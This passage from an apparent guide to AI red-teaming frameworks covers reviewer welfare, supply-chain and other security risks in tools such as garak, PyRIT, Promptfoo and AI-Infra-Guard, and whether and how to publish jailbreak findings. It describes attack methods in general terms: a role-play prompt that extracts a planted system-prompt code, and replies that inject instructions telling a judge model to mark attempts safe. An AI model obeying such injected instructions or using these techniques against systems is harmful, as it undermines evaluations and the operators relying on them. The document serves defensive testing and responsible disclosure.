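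Unlike the planted-code test, a full scan can produce hate speech, threats and descriptions of violence. A careful review of the passes may require a person to check 300 replies, which could mean hours of reading such material. Managers should tell reviewers beforehand which categories to expect and let them decline without giving a reason. Short sessions help, as does a screen that hides each reply until the reviewer opens it. A judge model can sort the replies first, so people read only the sample they need. Reviewers should also have someone to talk to afterwards, at the employer's expense.

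Some material is illegal to create or possess even for testing, especially sexual images of children. A team without specific legal authority should leave that category out of its scan.

### The framework as a target

The machine that runs the scan is a target for attackers because it holds the provider keys, the attack prompts and the results. A garak probe is Python code that runs with the user's permissions, so a probe from a stranger's repository can read anything the user can. The team should read such a probe before using it and run it in a container that holds only the test keys. Probes written as plain data, such as Augustus's YAML templates, carry less of this risk.

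The team could read every module and still install malicious code through a dependency, a package the framework needs to run. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call many model providers in one common format. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions collected environment variables, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to the attacker's server.

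Users who had not chosen LiteLLM themselves could still receive a malicious release if another package installed it without pinning the version (requiring one exact release). LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

The sources disagree about how long the danger lasted. LiteLLM says the package index quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes, while an NHS Digital alert to England's health service gives almost three hours. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package with Python's standard installer between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. A team checking its records should use that longest window and replace every credential on any machine that installed either version. The next day, Tencent released an update to AI-Infra-Guard that detects the malicious packages.

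LiteLLM's developers believe that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build pipeline. An attack framework in the shop's pipeline would also be a security tool with access to valuable keys. Storing a key in an environment variable does not protect it from malicious code on the same machine. The test keys should therefore work only for the test and expire soon after it. The team should also pin the framework and all its dependencies, and try updates on a machine without keys.

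Installation scripts can bypass this precaution. Tencent recommends installing AI-Infra-Guard by downloading a script from the project's main branch and running it immediately, so the user gets whatever the script contains at that moment. Downloading a numbered release and reading the script first takes a few minutes longer.

AI-Infra-Guard's web interface has no login, and users enter the target's API key there, so anyone who can reach the interface can start scans at the key owner's expense. OSV's *CVE-2026-5585* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a separate fault in version 4.0 that disclosed task information to remote attackers without a login. According to the entry, the reporter contacted Tencent early and got no response. The entry names only version 4.0, but later versions may also have the fault.

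Cankurt's review *AI-Infra-Guard*, updated on 6 November 2026, still warns that the tool's default installation has no authentication. The review covers releases only up to 4.5.1, so users of newer versions should check the current documentation. Until they confirm that a login exists, they should restrict the interface to their own machine or put it behind a separate login page.

The material under test can also contain attacks on the framework. A reply may include a prompt injection aimed at the judge model, such as an instruction to mark the attempt as safe. The judge needs no tools to give a verdict, so the team should not give it any. Tencent strengthened AI-Infra-Guard's scanning agents against prompt injection in May 2026. Scanners can also miss ordinary malicious code. OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* describes a flaw that let harmful add-ons for agents pass AI-Infra-Guard's inspection.

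Finally, a framework may send prompts and replies to another company even when it works as designed. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* explains that evaluations run on the user's machine by default, but generating the attacks and grading the replies are separate steps. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists what these steps send to the company's servers if the user has neither an OpenAI key nor a suitable ChatGPT login. Grading sends the prompt, the target's reply and the grading criteria. Generating attacks sends a description of the application and the user's email address. Login details also reach the company if the user types them into certain set-up forms.

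Users with their own key can send most of this work to a model provider of their choice. Some tests still require Promptfoo's servers, including those for harmful content, bias and indirect prompt injection. A setting turns off remote generation where the tool supports local generation, but Promptfoo warns that this is "not a network isolation guarantee". The tool still sends usage data, and several other functions still make network connections. Promptfoo directs customers who need complete isolation to its paid on-premises product.

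The shop loses nothing if Promptfoo's servers receive KESTREL-4417, but it could be harmed if they receive a reply containing a real customer's address or a system prompt describing an unreleased product. During the trial run, the team can record every outside network address the framework contacts and compare the list with the companies the shop has agreed to share data with.

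## Publishing attack tools and findings: risks, benefits and ways to release

After its scan, the shop's team has a working probe and a hit log of the prompts that made the chatbot reveal its code. Other companies could use both to test their own chatbots, but an attacker could use them to extract those companies' system prompts. The team therefore has to decide whether and how to publish them. Developers of whole frameworks and researchers who find new jailbreaks face the same decision, but the possible benefits and harms are greater.

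### Why publish

Mozilla argues in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* that no single team can solve AI security, and that keeping its tools to itself would leave the wider internet weaker. It has therefore released a free scanner from 0DIN, its AI security team. The scanner builds on garak, adding a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. Mozilla also offers free security assessments for companies that use AI without a red team or a clear idea of where their systems are weak. Derczynski and colleagues similarly wrote in *garak* that non-experts should be able to check a model quickly for specific weaknesses.

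Microsoft released PyRIT because it believed that sharing red-teaming resources helps the whole industry. In one exercise on a Copilot system, its red team used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the replies in hours instead of weeks. This is the company's own account of a single exercise, and it doesn't measure how quickly anyone fixed the problems the team found.

Open tools also let outsiders check claims. If a provider says its model resists a certain jailbreak, anyone with the same probe and permission to test can see whether it does. Outsiders can check the tools too. Because garak is open, Erez and colleagues could run its detectors, compare the results reply by reply, and show that the detectors were often wrong.

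The argument that publication leads to fixes is more contested. Derczynski and colleagues admit that releasing garak may at first help malicious users attack models. They expect a net gain because finding weaknesses tends to make systems safer when people report them, and because in conventional security, published exploits have prompted research into defences. But if a tester finds a leak with a public probe and doesn't report it, the system is no safer, and attackers can still use the same probe.

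### Why hold back

A framework reduces the skill that an attack requires. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, the Dreadnode co-author quoted earlier, told Help Net Security that the techniques in his company's agent were already public, so the agent changes access and scale. He acknowledged that this also affects the threat, because people can now combine and run attacks with less scripting expertise than before.

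Attack tools also let users combine attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists 45 attack strategies and 450 transformations, enough for more than 20,000 pairs of one strategy and one transformation. Many of these would be useless or nearly identical. Still, a developer who blocks a published prompt also has to consider its translated and encoded versions, which the attacker's software can produce automatically.

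The third objection is that developers cannot patch a model as they patch software. A software flaw is often in a few lines of code, and a correct patch removes it. A model's tendency to comply with a certain kind of role-play has no such location. The developer can train the model on examples of the attack or filter its inputs, but a rephrased attack may still get through.

One advantage of fixing a hosted model is that the fix reaches every user at once, whereas companies that run their own software are slow to install patches. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey which found that the typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. A hosted model's fix can therefore arrive sooner than a software patch, but it can also be less complete. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can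 neither remove the weakness entirely nor update the copies people already have.

### When publication favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes weighing the risks and benefits of publishing by comparing how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. A publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-to-run exploit code widens the zone to include people with very little expertise.

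For defenders, they apply the same two tests and add three more: publication has to bring in people who will work on a solution, an effective solution has to be possible, and it has to be cheap enough to spread. Conventional software usually does well on these tests. Their counterexample is a 2003 publication that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except replacing the master-key system, which would have had to be done building by building.

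The table applies these tests to three findings that an attack framework might produce.

| Finding | Available fix | Likely effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot reveals a planted code | the shop keeps real secrets out of the system prompt, which removes the danger | favours defence once the shop has done so |
| A jailbreak works on a hosted model | the provider adds a filter or retrains the model, which helps every user but may miss variants | depends on how well the fix generalises |
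| A jailbreak works on an open-weight model | the developer improves later versions, but existing copies stay vulnerable | favours attackers if the replies would help them do serious harm |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. Their reasons only partly apply to attack frameworks. They were thinking of AI that exploits social habits, as when criminals used it to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice, but a company whose product is jailbroken can at least try to change the product.

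Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the kind of argument Dheekonda makes when he points out that Dreadnode's techniques were already public. They think researchers should leave such considerations out and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The field as a whole can disclose a lot if every researcher reasons that the next paper adds only a little.

This rule seems too strict for a single old prompt. Microsoft included well-known, public jailbreaks in the first release of PyRIT, and leaving them out would not have removed them from the internet. The rule makes more sense when applied to the packaging, because the release gave the public a program that could send these scattered jailbreaks, score the replies and try again. Anyone who defends a framework by pointing out that its contents are already public still has to show that the program helps defenders more than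 attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe measure only the effect on security. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as holding companies to account, and these could justify a release that slightly helps attackers.

### What studies of software exploits found

Conventional security practitioners have decades of experience with published attack code. Much of the numerical evidence comes from work on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known vulnerability.

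*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which used data on the 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018. The researchers searched Exploit DB, a public archive, for proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to use a flaw. They also checked whether Metasploit or either of two similar frameworks contained a ready-made exploit. The record of attacks came from security companies' sensors.

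| Vulnerabilities | Number | Exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With proof-of-concept code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit in a framework | 283 | 37.1% |

Part of this gap could arise because exploit writers and attackers both prefer widely used products. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that takes account of the main vendors, the type of flaw and the number of public references to it. Proof-of-concept code still went with about 4.5 times the odds of exploitation, and a framework exploit with about 7.4 times the odds. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

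The 2023 version of EPSS covered 192,035 vulnerabilities. In a 30-day test in December 2022, sensors recorded attempts to exploit 60.5% of the vulnerabilities that had a Metasploit module. These made up 14.9% of all the vulnerabilities under attack, so attackers evidently did not need a Metasploit module for most of the vulnerabilities they tried to exploit.

An earlier study by Allodi and Massacci seems to contradict this. According to *Expected Exploitability* (2021), the study concluded that proof-of-concept code in Exploit DB is not a good indicator of real attacks. The two results can be reconciled. In the 2019 data, vulnerabilities with such code were far more likely than average to be attacked, but about five in six were not attacked within the year, so a defender who treated every published demonstration as a sign of an imminent attack would mostly be wrong.

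### Why the cause is hard to establish

The correlation does not show how many attacks the published code caused. The statistical model includes the vendor but not how many people use the product or how easy the flaw is to exploit, and both could attract researchers as well as attackers. The 2019 data also record only whether exploit code existed, so researchers may have published some of it after the attacks began, to explain them.

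The way attacks are detected could also inflate the link. The sensors recognise an attack by matching it to a known pattern, called a signature, that somebody has to write first. A public exploit makes the signature easier to write, so attacks that use the exploit may show up in the data while others are missed. The sensors also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers testing published code. Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity, but they had no reliable way to measure the share.

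Exploit code often appears soon after a vulnerability is announced, which makes it harder for researchers to compare attacks before and after the code's release. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 75,807 vulnerabilities, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time to publication of the code was two days, although a few late cases raised the mean to 91. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that the gap between the announcement of a vulnerability and the release of an exploit on GitHub has narrowed each year.

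Some attacks begin soon after exploit code is published. According to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*, the security company Trustwave set up honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks, to imitate five common business appliances. Attackers began exploiting one flaw six days after proof-of-concept code was released and another after 17 days. Two cases without a comparison group cannot show whether attackers would have exploited these flaws without the published code.

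Announcing a flaw can itself lead to more attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers were already using in secret. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That is the extreme case, but it shows why researchers who study exploit code need to separate the code's effect from the announcement's.

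In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to an experiment by comparing the vulnerabilities in these organisations' software with those of 26 large non-Chinese companies that did not yet have access. In the Glasswing organisations' software, the number of vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, in line with the increase in disclosures. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

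Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws available. If so, the thousandth exploit adds much less danger than the first. But the figures are small. They rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise, and they cover only the first three months after each disclosure. Companies also tend to announce flaws in their own products together with a fix, so the result is weak evidence about exploits published before a fix exists.

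These studies make it plausible that published exploits help some attackers, but they give no reliable estimate of how many attacks would not have happened without publication. The EPSS figures are not a forecast for garak or PyRIT, because jailbreaks have no public identifiers like those for software vulnerabilities, and no sensor network counts how often people use them.

### Misuse of the frameworks themselves

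Derczynski and colleagues and Dheekonda all accept that open frameworks could help attackers. This is a reasonable prediction, but neither the *garak* paper nor Dheekonda's comments to Help Net Security include a case in which a criminal used such a framework.

The abuse of stolen keys, the subject of Microsoft's case over its Azure OpenAI service, is a separate problem. A thief with a stolen key can use a model at someone else's expense without garak or PyRIT. The thief might also use a jailbreak, possibly one that a framework contains, but this should count as misuse of the framework only if there is evidence that the thief ran it or took the prompt from it.

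That evidence would be hard to get. A provider could search incoming prompts for matches with garak's public collection, but the same prompts may also appear in research papers and online forums. The provider also could not tell from a match whether the sender was a criminal or a company testing its own chatbot. Only the provider has the logs, so outsiders depend on it to publish what they contain.

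Researchers could use honeypots to study unauthorised use of language model attack tools, as has been done for Metasploit. In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier used four years of honeypot records to identify Metasploit-related activity and measure its share of all recorded attacks. For language models, the honeypot could be a fake company's chatbot with a planted code like KESTREL-4417. Nobody would have permission to scan it, so a run of known garak prompts would point to unauthorised use. The prompts might still come from a curious student, and the study would not measure harm to real companies.

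The tools may also be misused less than their power suggests. Someone who wants a single harmful answer needs only one prompt that works and has little use for a statistical report on 200 replies. A full scan sends thousands of well-known prompts, which makes the account easy for a provider to spot. A framework is more useful to an attacker who wants to develop new jailbreaks or attack many companies' chatbots, and those cases deserve the most attention.

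### Ways to release

Publication does not have to be all or nothing. The table compares five options.

| Option | What the public gets | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | the tool, prompts and results | anyone can run and check the test | attackers get everything at the same moment |
| Delay until a fix | everything, but later | the developer has time to act | some weaknesses never get a complete fix |
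| Redacted prompts | the method and scores, with parts of the prompts removed | readers learn how serious the problem is | they cannot repeat the test, and skilled attackers may fill the gaps |
| Gated access | a summary, with the full material for approved users | independent researchers can verify the claim | somebody has to vet the users, and copies may leak |
| Technique without payload | a working method with a harmless goal | companies can test their own systems | an attacker can substitute a harmful goal |

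The planted code is an example of the last option. The shop's team could publish its role-play prompt with KESTREL-4417 as the goal, which would show readers that the technique works without showing them anything dangerous. This protects the public only if the harmful request is the hard part of the attack. In a jailbreak, the technique is usually the valuable part, and garak's `IntentProbe` is designed to make the goal easy to replace.

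Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific insight is most useful to highly capable attackers, while code matters more to those who could not write it themselves. By that reasoning, publishing only a description of a probe, without the code, would mainly hold back unskilled attackers. It would also hold back companies without a red team, the users that Mozilla and garak's developers want to reach. No format completely separates these companies from unskilled attackers, so the release has to depend on who gets the material or when.

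Such limits were temporary for two language models from 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared mass-produced fake text, and called this staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students then built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. The team published the code, gave the larger trained models to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. In both cases the restriction delayed wider access, which is useful only if somebody uses the delay to prepare a defence.

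### How 0DIN divides its probes

Mozilla combines several of these options. Its open scanner includes 179 community probes in 35 vulnerability families, plus six probes from 0DIN's bug bounty programme. Mozilla says these six worked against AI systems in real use before it "closed the loop". Paying customers of the managed version get nearly 500 more probes from the bounty programme before public disclosure.

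If the collections do not overlap, the public gets about a quarter of all the probes, but just over 1% of those from the bounty programme. Mozilla plans to move more of the bounty probes into the open library as it discloses the vulnerabilities. The open library is therefore good for checking known weaknesses, but a company that wants to know about the newest attacks has to pay.

A sensible security reason for the split is that companies relying on a vulnerable model can use advance notice to add their own filters while the model's developer works on a fix. The bounties also cost money, and without income there might be fewer findings to publish later.

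Mozilla nevertheless has a commercial interest in the delay, because a probe loses much of its value as advance notice once it is free. In its announcement, Mozilla does not give a maximum waiting period or explain how it vets customers. A published deadline for each probe would let outsiders see whether Mozilla is waiting for a fix or protecting a product.

Gated prompts are also hard to keep secret. A scanner has to send each prompt to the customer's endpoint, where the customer can record it, even if Mozilla kept the collection on its own servers. Secrecy therefore depends on customers keeping their word, and the risk of a leak grows with each new customer.

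### Dreadnode and Llama Scout

Dreadnode took a different approach with its test of Meta's Llama Scout. The paper's appendix, which carries a content warning, presents eight selected findings with word-for-word outputs, including malicious code and instructions for self-harm. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication and that the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and as a research demonstration.

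Dreadnode had less reason to contact Meta than it would have had with a hosted model, because Llama Scout is an open model and Meta could not have repaired the copies that people had already downloaded. The attack techniques were also public. But Meta could have used the results to train later versions and warned the companies that host the model. Dreadnode could have messaged Meta and waited a few weeks with little trouble. Dheekonda had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks, so readers do not know whether the findings still apply.

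Publishing the outputs is harder to justify than publishing the method. Other researchers need the settings and prompts to repeat the test, and can use them to generate new outputs. But someone who wants the harmful instructions can copy them from the appendix without attacking any model. Dreadnode could have raised awareness by publishing the category, score and a short description of each finding, and offering the full text to researchers on request.

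### Disclosing a flaw that several models share

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected company privately and agrees with it on a publication date. With ordinary software, the finder often has just one company to tell, but a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Several competitors then have to fix their products, and they work at different speeds.

Suppose the shop's role-play prompt appears to exploit a weakness in the model itself and not just in the shop's instructions. The team has permission to test only its own chatbot, so it should not try the prompt on other providers' models without asking. The team can report the finding to its own provider, say that other models may be affected, and ask the other providers for permission to check.

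If the flaw affects several providers, the team should notify them all on the same day. Otherwise, one might announce a fix and alert attackers to a weakness the others have not yet heard about. For an open-weight model, the team should contact the developer and the main hosting companies, which can add filters. The team cannot reach every business that has built an application on these models, so the providers need to warn their customers. When many parties are involved, a neutral coordinator could pass on the reports, as the Zero Day Initiative does for software flaws.

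Each report should contain:

- the model's exact version, the date and the settings
- a plain description of the technique
- one working prompt with a harmless goal, such as revealing a planted code
- the number of attempts and failures, with the result for a plain request as a baseline
- how the team decided that a reply was a failure, and whether a person checked it
- the proposed publication date and a contact

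The team should send the report through the company's security channel and encrypt the working prompt. If harmful replies are essential evidence, it can describe them first and ask whether the provider wants the text. It should also read a bounty programme's terms before submitting anything. Some of the private programmes described earlier require participants to keep their findings secret, which could prevent the team from warning the other providers.

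How long to wait before publishing depends on what a fix involves. A provider may be able to add a filter in days, while retraining a model takes longer. Shevlane and Dafoe report that one of the students who reproduced GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because the delay for software is often about a month. That comparison assumes that defences take equally long to build in both cases. Even for software, a month can be too short. Mosk found that, among flaws the Zero Day Initiative reported before companies had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Glasswing organisations fixed 28% within 90 days and other vendors fixed 35%.

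A reasonable plan for the shop's team would look like this. The intervals are an example, not a standard.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | send the report to all affected providers |
| Day 7 | contact again anyone who has not replied |
| Day 30 | ask what has changed and agree on how to retest |
| Day 90 | publish the technique in general terms, with the failure rates |
| After a successful retest | publish the prompts, or offer them to garak as a probe |

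The team should bring the dates forward if attackers are already using the flaw, and extend them if a provider can show that it is close to a fix. The retest needs newly written prompts, because a filter may block only the reported wording. If one provider never responds, waiting indefinitely would leave its customers unaware of the risk. Publishing a general description without the prompts would warn them without giving attackers a working example.

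garak has an option to automatically upload the vulnerabilities it discovers to the AI Vulnerability Database. A team in the middle of a coordinated disclosure should also leave this option off until publication, to avoid sharing the finding by accident.

### What a licence can restrain

garak and the 0DIN scanner both use the Apache 2.0 licence. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the relevant copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also disclaims any warranty, and users who sue over patents in the software can lose their patent rights to it.

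The licence does not limit what people use the software for. A developer could write one that forbids attacks without permission, but the software would then no longer be open source under the usual definition, which prohibits restrictions on particular uses. Under such a licence, honest testers would have to ask their lawyers whether it allowed an unusual job. A criminal willing to break computer-misuse law is unlikely to obey a copyright licence, and the developer could enforce it only after identifying the criminal.

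A supplier that gates access by contract can check customers' identities, forbid them to pass on the prompts, and stop sending updates to anyone who does, but it cannot retrieve a prompt that a customer has copied. A developer also cannot take back an open release by changing the licence later, because people who already have a copy keep their rights to that version.
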